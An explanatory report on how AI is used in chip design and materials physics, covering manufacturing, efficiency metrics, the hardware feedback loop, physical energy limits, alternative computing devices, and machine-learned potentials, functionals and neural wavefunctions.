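# AI for physics and chip design as a route to better computing hardware

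## How chips are made and where learned models enter

AI chips are processors specialised for the arithmetic behind modern AI. Training and running a large model mostly involves multiplying and adding numbers on an enormous scale, so the quality and quantity of these chips do much to determine how fast AI develops. Scientists and engineers now use AI to improve the chips. Some train models that predict how electrons and atoms behave, and use them to look for new materials. Others use machine learning to arrange circuits on the silicon, or language models to write the code that defines those circuits. Better AI could in principle lead to better chips, which would then speed up further progress in AI. The strength of this effect depends on the many industrial steps between an idea for a chip and a working machine.

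### From silicon to the data centre

A chip starts as silicon, a semiconductor. Silicon conducts electricity moderately well, and manufacturers can change how well by adding traces of other elements. The transistors on the silicon are switches without moving parts. A small voltage on one terminal of a transistor controls whether current can flow between two others. A few transistors make a logic gate, such as one whose output is on only when both of its inputs are on. Gates combine into adders, multipliers and memory cells.

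The interconnect is the metal wiring that joins the transistors, in layers stacked above them, and it now limits chip speed too. Smaller transistors switch faster, but they force the wires closer together, which slows the signals, so moving a number across a chip can take about as long as computing it. Researchers are therefore looking for new materials for wires as well as transistors.

Chips can have billions of transistors, too many to draw by hand, so designers write register-transfer level code (RTL), which describes what the chip's circuits do in each clock cycle. For example, a line of RTL might set a register, which stores one number, to the sum of two other registers at every clock tick. RTL looks like an ordinary program, but it describes circuits that all work at the same time.

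Electronic design automation (EDA) software turns this text into a design that a factory can build. One program translates the RTL into a list of small standard circuits, called cells, and the connections between them. Another positions each cell and finds a path for every wire. Others simulate the circuit, prove that parts of its logic are correct, and confirm that signals arrive in time. All of this work is specific to one manufacturing process. *How AI Chips Are Made*, an introduction from the policy think tank IAPS, explains that the factory supplies a design kit with the information designers need for its process. The designers then send the finished design to the factory, a step called tape-out because the file was once sent on magnetic tape.

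The factory, or fab, first makes photomasks, which work like stencils for the layers of the chip. It coats a silicon wafer, usually 300 millimetres across, with a light-sensitive chemical and shines ultraviolet light through a mask. Developing the coating opens gaps in it, and the fab etches away the material exposed by the gaps. The fab then repeats the cycle with another pattern. It builds the transistors first and then the wiring. The whole process takes hundreds of steps, and a defect at any of them can spoil a chip. But the fab processes the whole wafer together, so a single pass through all the steps produces trillions of transistors.

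Another plant usually cuts the wafer into separate chips, tests them and packages the good ones. In an AI chip, the processor shares its package with high-bandwidth memory. Three companies make nearly all of this memory. *What you need to know about AI chips*, from the research institute Epoch AI, calls it the most expensive component, and perhaps the tightest constraint on production in late 2025. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips. The packaged chips are mounted on boards, which go into servers in data-centre racks. Each chip draws around 1,000 watts. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the largest known data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

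### What counts as better hardware

The usual unit of computing work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. A chip's speed is the number of FLOPs it performs per second, written FLOP/s. Because a data centre has a limited power supply and its owner has a limited budget, FLOP/s per watt and FLOP/s per dollar are more useful to a buyer than speed alone.

OpenAI developed its first chip, Jalapeño, with the chip maker Broadcom. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) lists a top speed of 13,400 trillion FLOP/s for 4-bit numbers at a rated 700 watts, or about 19 trillion FLOP/s per watt. For 8-bit numbers, the top speed is 3,400 trillion FLOP/s, or about 5 trillion per watt, so a FLOP/s figure means little if the precision isn't given.

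Nvidia's flagship chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, but by Epoch AI's figures the later one performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Lower-precision numbers have contributed to such gains, since halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's throughput. Most of that gain has already been made, because common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. Epoch AI also measures the performance per dollar that buyers actually got, which has grown 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. Human engineers achieved most of this progress, so anyone claiming that AI has sped up hardware development would need to show faster progress than this.

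Epoch AI's overview gives two inconsistent rates of improvement in computation per watt in the same sentence. One is roughly 40% a year, which would double efficiency in about two years. The other is a doubling time of 2.7 years, which means 29% a year. The slower rate is probably closer to the truth, because the overview also finds a threefold gain between two Nvidia chips, the A100 of 2020 and the B200 of 2024, which is about 32% a year.

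None of these ratios captures memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can move to and from its memory each second. Jalapeño's is up to 15.4 terabytes a second. At 4-bit precision, the chip can perform about 870 operations in the time it needs to fetch one byte. A language model answering a single user needs only four operations per byte, because each 4-bit number in the model occupies half a byte and is used in one multiplication and one addition. The arithmetic circuits therefore sit mostly idle unless about 200 users share each read of the model, by a rough estimate that ignores the other data the chip has to move. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) likewise describes raw computation as the limit on reading a prompt and memory bandwidth as the greater limit on writing an answer.

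The difference is large enough to change estimates of growth across the whole industry. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity, counted in 8-bit operations, grew 2.6-fold. The higher figure is based on an index that compares chips on memory and chip-to-chip links as well as FLOP/s, according to *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026).

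Chip designers judge a circuit by its power, performance and area (PPA). Area matters because more copies of a smaller circuit fit on the same wafer. Improving one of the three can worsen the others, and there are trade-offs within performance too. In a November 2026 account of its chip-design work, OpenAI mentions changes that let a processor finish an instruction in fewer clock cycles but make every cycle longer. Going from four cycles of 1 nanosecond to three of 1.4 nanoseconds, for example, slows the instruction from 4 nanoseconds to 4.2. PPA figures also tend to describe one block of a chip. If a block fills a fifth of the chip, cutting its area by 10% saves 2% of the chip's total area.

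### Two kinds of AI

The AI systems at work in this chain fall into two kinds, and news reports often run them together.

Specialised models learn to solve one physical problem from data about it. For example, a simulation may take hours to compute the energy of an arrangement of atoms. A surrogate model trains on the results of many such simulations and then predicts the energy of a new arrangement in a fraction of the time. A surrogate that predicts both the energy of the atoms and the forces on them is called a machine-learned potential. Its training data often come from density functional theory (DFT), the standard approximate method for computing how electrons behave in a material. Specialised models cannot read a specification or hold a conversation, and they become unreliable on inputs far from their training data.

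Some specialised tools learn to lay out chips from scored attempts. AlphaChip, from Google DeepMind, uses reinforcement learning, in which it tries many arrangements of a chip's blocks and adjusts itself according to how well each one scores. Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* credits it with layouts for three generations of Google's AI chips. The article also reports more than 100 production tape-outs with DSO.ai, a tool from the EDA company Synopsys that searches through design settings.

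General language models, trained mainly on text and code, enter the chain differently, by doing an engineer's work. Given a goal, a model writes or rewrites RTL, runs an EDA tool on the result, reads the report and tries again. In OpenAI's work with the chip company AMD, the model used Synopsys tools to verify that each rewritten block behaved as before and to see how the change affected power, performance and area. The large EDA companies have built their own agents that work the same way. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) describes a loop in which an older, deterministic program, which always gives the same answer to the same input, checks whatever the model proposes. The published speed-ups all come from vendors or their customers and use different baselines, so they are weak evidence of which agent is best.

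This kind of checking is a large part of why language models are usable here. A model that is wrong nine times out of ten can still be valuable if a tool reliably rejects the wrong answers, but running the tool on every answer takes time. The two kinds of AI can be combined, with a surrogate model speeding up each trial and a language model choosing which trials to run.

Much of the benefit so far comes from modest tasks. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, told Tom's Hardware that some of the biggest gains lie in turning informal English instructions into formal descriptions that a tool can act on, such as descriptions of the metal networks that carry power across a chip.

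| Layer | Specialised models | General language models |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Predict the properties of candidate materials | Plan simulations and interpret the results |
| Transistors and interconnect | Imitate slow simulations of devices and wires | Set up and run simulation tools |
| Circuits (RTL) | Small role | Write, rewrite and test the code |
| Layout | Place blocks and tune settings (AlphaChip, DSO.ai) | Operate the EDA tools |
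| Manufacture | Model process steps and spot defects | Help engineers with analysis |
| Data centre | Tune cooling and power use | Write the low-level programs that run on the chips |

### The hardware loop

The idea that machines might improve machines is older than any of these tools. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion".

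A weaker version of the argument requires only that AI give engineers real help, even if it isn't superhuman. In announcing Jalapeño, OpenAI (2026) said that the models it serves to users are helping to improve the equipment that will run future models. In this hardware loop, better AI leads to better computing hardware, which then improves AI because developers can train larger models or run more copies of them for the same money and power.

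Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes three feedback loops in its essay *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In a software loop, AI improves the algorithms and data that produce AI. In a chip technology loop, it improves the quality of chips, and in a chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips and factories. The last two both involve hardware, but design work can drive only the chip technology loop.

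Good's argument covers design but not manufacture. This omission hardly matters for software, because every existing chip can run a better algorithm once someone has written it. But a fab must make each copy of a better chip, and the new design does not improve older chips, which stay in use for years. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the release of the last frontier model to use it.

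Jalapeño shows both speeds in one project. OpenAI began using its o3-mini model on the design in early 2025 and planned the first deployment for the end of 2026. That plan put almost two years between the model's first contribution and the chip's first useful work, even though the step from initial design to tape-out took only nine months. Once samples existed, OpenAI's newer models wrote programs for them. OpenAI reports that these programs ran selected parts of one language model 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as versions by human experts, without any new silicon.

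In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that an agent based on its Kimi K3 model had designed, optimised and verified a prototype AI chip in 48 hours without human help. Ning (2026), in *大模型涉足半导体设计，EDA会“颤抖”吗？*, points out that the agent used open-source tools and a cell library for a 45-nanometre process, several generations behind the leading edge, and that no one sent the design to a factory. Moonshot itself called the work an early proof of concept. Ning adds that a design that gets through the tools may still fail at tape-out, and one that tapes out may still be unfit for mass production.

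The need for physical experiments also slows learning. Software can check an agent's rewritten RTL, but someone has to deposit a new metal for wires on a wafer and measure it, even if the prediction was good. Forethought gives this as one reason to expect automation of chip research to come after automation of AI research. Another is that much of the expertise is passed on through apprenticeship and isn't in any training set. Forethought estimates that the main delay in the software loop is about three months, the time to train a new leading model, whereas bringing a new chip technology into production takes many months and building a fab takes years. A slow loop can still be powerful, because acceleration also depends on how much each round of research yields.

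## How much better physics allows hardware to become

However good AI becomes at chip research, physics limits what that research can achieve. The best-understood limit concerns energy, and Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, derived it in 1961.

### The Landauer limit

Suppose a box holds a single molecule that stores one bit, with the left half of the box meaning 0 and the right half meaning 1. Erasing the bit means leaving the molecule in the left half, wherever it began. This halves the number of states the box could be in, so its entropy, which measures that number, falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2, which at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of heat. Slow compression with a piston gives the same result. One molecule in a volume v exerts a pressure of kT/v, so squeezing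 it from the whole box into half takes work of ∫(kT/v)dv = kT ln 2, all of which leaves the box as heat.

At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the Landauer limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. Experiments have come close to it. *Information Physics of Intelligence* (2025) cites one in which the bit was the position of a tiny particle held in place by laser light.

A FLOP takes in two numbers and puts out one, so it loses information. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) assumes that an 8-bit FLOP erases about ten bits, eight from the loss of one input and a couple more from intermediate steps. That puts the minimum energy at 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per FLOP. The assumption is optimistic, since a circuit that discards the result of every gate could erase hundreds of bits.

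NVIDIA rates its Blackwell Ultra chip at up to 1,400 watts and 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit FLOP/s. That works out to 280 femtojoules (2.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules) per FLOP, about ten million times the minimum. NVIDIA rates the newer Rubin chip at 17.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit FLOP/s, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* gives its power rating as 2,300 watts. If that is right, Rubin needs about 130 femtojoules per FLOP, still more than four million times the minimum. Both estimates use peak speeds, which real workloads don't reach.

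*Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026) puts the energy use of today's accelerators at 10,000 to 100,000 femtojoules per operation, far above the 66 or so that Rubin uses per 4-bit FLOP at peak. The gap is probably due to precision, since Rubin's ordinary 32-bit arithmetic uses about 18,000 femtojoules per FLOP, which is within the paper's range. The paper's goal for a future generation of hardware is 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation, so Rubin's peak 4-bit figure is already toward the upper end of the target range.

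### Limits that bind sooner

Heat would keep randomly flipping a bit held by an energy barrier of only kT ln 2. The chance of a flip falls roughly as e^(−E/kT), where E is the height of the barrier. With a barrier of 40 kT, the chance is about 1 in 2 × 10¹⁷. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion clock cycles a second, so even that would allow hundreds of errors every second. Mamaluy and colleagues put the practical minimum for reliable logic at about 100 kT, or 0.0004 femtojoules, per switching event. They calculate that a state-of-the-art transistor uses 0.03 to 0.05 femtojoules, about a hundred times as much. Neural networks tolerate some errors, so their arithmetic might work below 100 kT.

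The voltage is harder to reduce. A conventional transistor works by raising and lowering an energy barrier between its two ends. Electrons have a spread of thermal energies, and the share that can get over the barrier falls exponentially as the barrier rises. Changing the current tenfold therefore takes at least (kT/q) ln 10 of gate voltage, where q is the charge of an electron. That is 60 millivolts at room temperature in any semiconductor. A transistor that passes 100,000 times as much current when on as when off needs a swing of at least 300 millivolts, plus more to deliver the current quickly.

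Charging a capacitance C to a voltage V and draining it again uses CV² of energy, so lowering the voltage from today's 0.7 volts to 0.2 would cut that energy by a factor of 12. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) collects several estimates of how low the voltage can go in CMOS (the standard type of transistor circuit). The theoretical minimum is 36 millivolts, but a transistor would then pass only about four times as much current when on as when off. In one study of a multiplier, energy per operation was lowest at about 0.2 volts, because at lower voltages the circuit runs so slowly that leakage cancels the saving. Another estimate puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts.

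Some of that leakage is quantum tunnelling. An electron has a small chance of passing through a barrier it lacks the energy to climb, and the chance rises exponentially as the barrier gets thinner. Electrons can tunnel through the gate's insulation or, in very short transistors, straight from one end to the other. Ho and colleagues calculate that if each transistor in an H100 leaked 10 nanoamps, the chip would waste 520 of its 700 watts. Manufacturers avoided this by changing the transistor's shape. In a FinFET, the gate wraps around three sides of a raised channel, which gives it better control of the channel. One measurement that Ho and colleagues cite implies a loss of 0.01 watts for the whole chip. Transistors tuned for speed leak far more, so leakage still constrains design.

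Wires have improved less. Their capacitance is about 2 picofarads per centimetre almost regardless of size, and Ho and colleagues found no real change in industry figures between 2007 and 2022. At 0.7 volts, charging and discharging one millimetre of wire takes about 100 femtojoules, more than Rubin uses for a 4-bit FLOP. Narrower wires have slightly less capacitance but much more resistance, especially in copper, so signals slow down.

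Fetching data from memory takes even more energy, about 5,000 femtojoules per bit, so fetching a 4-bit number uses some 300 times as much energy as using it once. At that energy per bit, running Rubin's memory at its full 19.2 terabytes per second would take around 770 watts, a third of the chip's reported power rating. Sharing each read among many users therefore saves energy as well as time.

| Event | Energy (femtojoules) | Multiple of the Landauer limit for one bit |
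|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at the limit | 0.0000029 | 1 |
| Switching event at the reliability floor | 0.0004 | 140 |
| Switching one modern transistor | 0.03–0.05 | 10,000–17,000 |
| One 4-bit FLOP on Rubin, at peak | 66 | 23 million |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 600 | 210 million |
| Reading one bit from memory | 5,000 | 1.7 billion |

### How far conventional chips can go

Ho and colleagues used these quantities to estimate the best efficiency that conventional chips could reach. Their model adds the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging wires:

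energy per FLOP = Q × N + c × L × N × V²

Here Q is the energy per switch, N the number of switches per FLOP, c the capacitance of a metre of wire, L the average length of wire charged per switch, and V the voltage. The formula assumes that each switch charges one wire, and it omits leakage, which turned out to be negligible.

They gave each quantity a range. A bare 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, of which a tenth might switch in a given cycle, so N ranges from 30 to 3,000, with the upper end allowing for control circuits and other overheads. Q runs from 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules, L from 12.5 to 190 nanometres and V from 0.1 to 0.6 volts. The most optimistic value of c is a tenth of today's. At the middle of all these ranges, transistors and wires each use about 0.05 femtojoules per FLOP, so perfecting the transistor alone would at most halve the energy per FLOP.

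The model then drew random values from the ranges many times. The typical result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit FLOPs per joule, or 0.21 femtojoules per FLOP. To compare this with the H100's 16-bit performance, Ho and colleagues assumed that the energy of a FLOP grows with the square of its precision, so they divided the FLOPs per joule by 16. This gave 207 times the H100's efficiency. The results varied widely, and Ho and colleagues summarise them as room for a 50- to 1,000-fold improvement.

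The estimate dates from 2023, and later work has mostly reused it. Davidson and colleagues, for example, adopt the 200-fold figure for the current type of chip. Based on its reported power rating, Rubin is about 170-fold short of the estimated limit at 16 bits and 310-fold short at 4 bits. The gap is wider at 4 bits because real chips save less energy from low precision than the square rule predicts. Recent progress has come mainly at lower precision. Rubin's peak efficiency is only about 1.2 times the H100's at 16 bits, but 2.7 times at 8 bits.

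Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports an improvement of roughly 40% a year, and at that rate a 310-fold gain would take 17 years. A US government roadmap, *Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades Research and Development Roadmap* (Kaarsberg and Shankar, 2024), sets a goal of a 1,000-fold gain in 20 years. That is more than the central estimate allows, and it would put chips at the optimistic end of the range that Ho and colleagues give, unless some of the gain came from new kinds of device.

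The 200-fold figure is probably too high for whole systems, because Ho and colleagues count only short wires like those inside an arithmetic unit and leave out the longer connections to memory. But it may be too low for computing in general, because they exclude analogue, optical and reversible designs, and processors that compute inside their memory.

### Ways around the limits

A **tunnelling transistor** would avoid the 60-millivolt rule by using tunnelling, which is a form of leakage in ordinary transistors. Its electrons tunnel through a barrier instead of climbing over it, and the gate switches the tunnelling on and off, so the spread of thermal energies matters much less. A **negative-capacitance transistor** keeps the ordinary barrier but adds a ferroelectric layer to the gate, which amplifies the effect of the applied voltage. *The Incredible Shrinking Transistor*, a newsletter article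 on the industry's options, puts the target for a new transistor at under 300 millivolts with acceptable switching speed. That would cut switching energy more than fivefold compared with 0.7 volts. Laboratories have made both types of device, but the main factories don't use either for processors. Tunnelling transistors have tended to pass too little current to switch quickly.

**Superconducting logic** uses currents that flow without resistance, usually at about 4 kelvin. Cooling alone does not get around the Landauer limit. Erasing a bit at 4 kelvin releases 75 times less heat than at 300 kelvin, but even a perfect refrigerator needs 74 joules of work to remove each joule, so the total energy used is the same. Superconducting logic therefore saves energy only if its switches use so little that the total is lower even with cooling included. Researchers at Yokohama University have developed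 such a switch that is also reversible, and Sandia National Laboratories (2022) includes it in a review of the field. *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)*, a sceptical blog post, objects that the components need extreme cold and are larger than ordinary transistors.

**Optical computing** avoids charging long wires, and a single channel can carry many signals at once in different colours. The same post rates it the most promising of the alternatives for that reason. So far, light mainly moves data, as in the optical links NVIDIA builds into the package of its Spectrum-6 network switch. Arithmetic with light is harder, because beams of light barely affect one another and converting signals between light and electricity uses energy.

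**Analogue computing** could reduce the number of switching events. According to Mamaluy and colleagues, a digital multiplication and addition takes thousands of them. One proposed analogue cell uses two transistors, a capacitor and a handful of charge transfers. The cell would need transistors with a smooth, predictable response, but manufacturers have spent decades perfecting ones that are either on or off. Companies including IBM have built analogue test chips that run neural networks, but noise limits their precision, and converting the results to digital form offsets part of the saving. Tkachenko (2025) points out in *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks* that the Landauer limit doesn't directly apply to continuous analogue computation, and concludes that the unavoidable energy dissipation in a physical neural network comes from its memory.

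### Reversible computing

Reversible computing avoids erasing information. An ordinary AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so nobody can work out the input from that output. A reversible gate keeps enough information to run backwards, so the Landauer limit sets no minimum on the energy it dissipates.

Such circuits are attractive in practice because they can recover the energy stored on their wires. Abruptly connecting a wire of capacitance C to a fixed voltage V wastes ½CV² as heat, however good the switch. If the supply voltage instead rises gradually over a time t, the current is CV/t, and the heat lost in a resistance R is (CV/t)² × R × t, or (RC/t) × CV². Doubling t therefore halves the loss. The circuit later returns the charge to the power supply, which works like a pendulum.

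Reversible computing has several drawbacks. *RENESIS* (2026), a design tool that converts ordinary circuits into reversible ones, has to add signal lines and steps that undo intermediate results. For each circuit, it compares this overhead with the energy recovered. Near-perfect recovery would also require extremely slow switching and a power supply that oscillates with almost no loss, according to *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* (2021). Even so, Sandia National Laboratories (2023) concluded from models of six chip generations that reversible computing could exceed the limits of conventional logic by orders of magnitude.

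The hardware is far behind the models. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* recounts that researchers at MIT built reversible test systems in the 1990s. The London start-up Vaire has since made a test chip, Ice River, with the oscillating power supply on the chip. Vaire kept the logic simple, and eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50% of energy* lists only adders and shift registers. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports an energy-recovery factor of 1.41 for an adder, where anything above 1 is a net gain. This fits the power saving of around 30% reported in TechRadar's *More like a pendulum than a hammer*. Conventional AI chips gain about as much in a year, and Ice River uses a 22-nanometre process, well behind the leading edge.

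Cost may be a bigger obstacle to reversible computing than physics is. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 in 2023 at $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000. If a reversible version had the same price, ran at a tenth of the speed and used a tenth of the energy per operation, matching one H100 would take ten of them. That would cost an extra $270,000 and save $2,700 of electricity. Reversible chips would have to be much cheaper, or power much scarcer, to be worth buying.

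### New physics or better design

Better chip design can still improve hardware a lot without a new kind of transistor. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit FLOP it performs per clock cycle. Even if only a third of them serve 16-bit work, that is ten times what a bare multiplier needs. More specialised chips can cut this overhead, but they do fewer kinds of work. Designers can also shorten wires, keep data closer to the arithmetic and fetch it less often.

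Other gains depend on materials and manufacturing. Better insulation between wires would reduce their capacitance by at most about fourfold compared with ordinary silicon dioxide, since even a vacuum has a quarter of silicon dioxide's dielectric constant. Existing transistors can run at lower voltages, but this makes the chips slower, so an owner has to buy more of them.

Gains beyond that need different devices. If a 4-bit FLOP has to erase about five bits, Rubin uses about 4.6 million times the Landauer minimum. The central estimate for conventional chips covers a factor of about 300. The remaining factor of 15,000 is out of reach for ordinary digital logic, as is any transistor that needs less than 60 millivolts per tenfold change in current. Reversible logic is an exception because it doesn't need different devices, as Ice River shows by running on ordinary transistors. Reversible logic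 would need new circuits, power supplies and design tools, but no new physics.

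## Learned models of electrons and atoms

Better transistors, memories and wires depend on how electrons and atoms behave in materials, including some that nobody has made yet. In principle, a computer can predict this from the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, given only the elements and positions of the atoms. Solving it exactly takes far too long for anything larger than a few atoms, so researchers approximate. Machine learning can make the approximations faster or more accurate.

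### Why electrons are hard to compute

The equation's solution, the wavefunction, assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all the electrons. The squared size of that number gives the probability of the arrangement. Each electron has three coordinates, so N electrons have 3N. With ten grid points per coordinate, storing the wavefunction takes 1,000 numbers for one electron, a million for two and 10⁴² for the 14 electrons of a silicon atom. Electrons repel each other, so solving for each one separately gives the wrong answer. Some representations are more efficient than a grid, but the computation needed for an exact solution still grows exponentially with the number of electrons.

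DFT works with the electron density, the average number of electrons per unit of volume at each point. The density depends on three coordinates however many electrons there are, so the same coarse grid needs only 1,000 numbers. The energy is then a sum of four parts:

E = T + E(nuclei) + E(repulsion) + E(xc)

T is the kinetic energy the electrons would have if they didn't interact. The next two terms are the attraction between the electrons and the nuclei, and the electron cloud's repulsion of itself. The exchange-correlation energy, E(xc), covers everything else, mainly how electrons avoid one another. DFT would be exact if anyone knew the formula for E(xc). Researchers instead choose among hundreds of approximate formulas, called functionals.

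To do the calculation, the program guesses a density, works out the average field it produces, and solves for one wave, or orbital, per electron in that field. The orbitals give a new density, and the program repeats the process until the density stops changing. It also has to keep every orbital mathematically perpendicular to every other. N orbitals form about N² pairs, and the work for each pair grows with the size of the material, so the total work grows roughly as N³. Doubling the number of atoms multiplies the work by about eight. *Unlocking device-scale atomistic modelling of phase-change memory materials* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) puts the limit for direct quantum simulation at about a thousand atoms. A cube of silicon with that many atoms is less than 3 nanometres wide.

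### Machine-learned potentials

A machine-learned potential leaves out the electrons. Its input is the element and position of each atom, and it computes the energy as a sum of one contribution per atom:

E = E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₙ

Each atom's contribution depends on its neighbours, typically those within 0.4 to 0.6 nanometres. Many potentials also pass learned summaries of each atom's surroundings between neighbours, which extends the range. An atom has about the same number of neighbours in a large block of material as in a small one, so doubling the number of atoms only doubles the computation.

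The force on an atom is the downhill slope of the energy, F = −∂E/∂r, where r is the atom's position. If a network predicts the forces directly, they might not correspond to any energy, and a simulated material could then heat up without any energy being added. A molecular dynamics program repeatedly computes the forces and moves every atom forward in time by one or two femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds). Simulating a nanosecond takes up to a million steps.

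Training sets of DFT results can be very large. *UniFFBench* (2025) lists half a billion structures in the training set of UMA, a family of potentials from Meta. A user can fine-tune a general model on a few hundred to a few thousand calculations for one material.

Matbench Discovery, a common test, measures how well a model picks out the stable crystals from about 250,000 hypothetical ones. *ILMlip* (Hänseroth and Dreßler, 2026) reports that the best score rose from 0.57 to 0.94 in about three years, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The leading model took 3,600 GPU-hours to train, or 150 days on a single chip. But the test labels crystals as stable based on DFT calculations, so even a perfect score would only show that a model matches DFT.

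The most accurate models are also slow. Hänseroth and Dreßler designed theirs for speed and measured several potentials on one Nvidia B200. At one femtosecond per step, their measurements imply the following times for one nanosecond of 10,000 copper atoms:

| Potential | Stability score | Time for one nanosecond |
|---|---|---|
| MACE (medium) | 0.85 (sister model) | 9 days |
| ILMlip, largest | 0.91 | 5.4 hours |
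| NEP89 | None given | 76 minutes |
| DPA-4.1C | 0.80 | 45 minutes |
| ILMlip, small | 0.79 | 14 minutes |

Copper is a favourable speed test for the small ILMlip model, because the model's neighbour range varies by element and for copper includes 18 neighbours instead of the 78 within 0.6 nanometres. Even so, progress has been fast. *UMA* (2025) reported a speed of 1.4 nanoseconds a day for 1,000 atoms on one GPU. The small ILMlip model simulates about 100 nanoseconds a day for 10,000 atoms, though on a newer chip and with lower accuracy.

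A high score on static crystals doesn't guarantee a good simulation. Each predicted force determines where the atoms go next, so small errors can push a simulation into arrangements that the model handles badly. In *FACTO*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) ranked 46 models on crystals, on motion at realistic temperatures and on the forces between isolated pairs of atoms. Two models that scored slightly higher than theirs on crystals came 24th and 26th overall. Their own models took the top four places, so the choice of tests may have helped them, but independent work also suggests that models differ widely in how reliably they run simulations. In *UniFFBench*, the time per step varied only fourfold between models, but practical efficiency varied more than 53-fold once failed simulations counted against them.

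Heat conduction is another weakness, and an important one for chips. It depends on how atoms vibrate, which depends on the curvature of the energy. A model can get this curvature wrong even when the energy is nearly right. The potential in *Pressure-transferable universal machine-learning potentials* (2026) has an average energy error of 20 millielectronvolts per atom, less than the thermal energy kT at room temperature. But its error score for thermal conductivity is 0.38, where 0 is perfect and the leading model on Matbench Discovery scores 0.08.

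### Learned density functionals

A potential trained on DFT reproduces DFT's errors. Learned functionals address those errors by replacing the approximate formula for E(xc) with a trained model.

Microsoft's Skala is the best-known example. It takes numbers describing the electron density at 10,000 to a million points around a molecule and predicts the exchange-correlation energy. Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, trained it on about 400,000 energy differences from wavefunction calculations, which require much more computation. On a standard set of molecular tests, its weighted average error is 2.8 kilocalories per mole. The usual target is 1, and even an error of that size in an energy barrier changes the predicted reaction rate about fivefold at room temperature. One of the best conventional functionals has an error of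 3.2, but it is a hybrid, a type of functional whose computing time grows as N⁴ or faster. Skala's computing time grows as N³, like that of ordinary DFT.

Training a functional is harder than fitting a curve to energies, because the functional also changes the density. Abdallah, Jin and colleagues (2026) report this problem with an early version of their functional in *Machine-learned exchange-correlation functionals for molecules, solids, and reactive surfaces*. Its error was 3.2 kilocalories per mole on the fixed densities used in training, but 4.5 in the full DFT loop, where the density depends on the functional. Retraining it on the densities it produced closed the gap. Skala's training ends with a similar stage.

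Skala's large limitation for hardware, as Abdallah and colleagues point out, is that it doesn't yet support repeating structures, which rules out ordinary calculations on crystals. Accurate training data are also much scarcer for solids than for molecules. Abdallah and colleagues' own functional, CIDER26SS, learns from both molecules and metal surfaces. They tested it on a long-standing puzzle about carbon monoxide on platinum, in which standard functionals place the molecule in a hollow between metal atoms, while experiments find it on top of one. CIDER26SS predicted the correct site even when its training data included no solid platinum or platinum surfaces. This is good evidence that it can generalise to an unfamiliar metal, although the test problem comes from catalysis rather than chips.

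An approach that takes less computation is to leave the functional alone and correct its results. The band gap, the energy needed to lift an electron into a state where it can carry current, is an obvious candidate. Common functionals give silicon a gap of about 0.6 electronvolts, roughly half the measured 1.1. In *A data-driven approach for systematic correction of electronic bandgaps*, Carvalho, Marif and colleagues (2026) trained one correction that works with two of the most widely used functionals and brings their gaps close to experiment. It nearly matches the accuracy of methods that need far more computation, but it doesn't correct the errors in the density and the energy.

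### Neural wavefunctions

Some researchers represent the wavefunction itself with a neural network. The network takes the position of every electron, with the nuclei held in place, and outputs the value of the wavefunction for that arrangement. It can compute any value when needed, so it doesn't have to store a table of 10⁴² numbers.

The basic method needs no training data. By a theorem of quantum mechanics, no trial wavefunction can have an average energy below that of the true ground state, so a lower energy is always better. For hydrogen, which has a single electron, one trial wavefunction is e^(−ar), where r is the distance from the nucleus in units of 0.053 nanometres and a is adjustable. Its average energy is 27.2 × (a²/2 − a) electronvolts. This is −13.1 at a = 0.8 and reaches its minimum of −13.6, the exact ground-state energy, at a = 1.

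A neural wavefunction is a wavefunction represented by a neural network with many thousands of adjustable numbers. The program draws random electron arrangements with the probabilities given by the current wavefunction, averages their energy, and adjusts the network to lower that average. Swapping two electrons with the same spin must reverse the sign of the wavefunction. FermiNet, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, ensures this by using determinants, which change sign when two of their rows are swapped.

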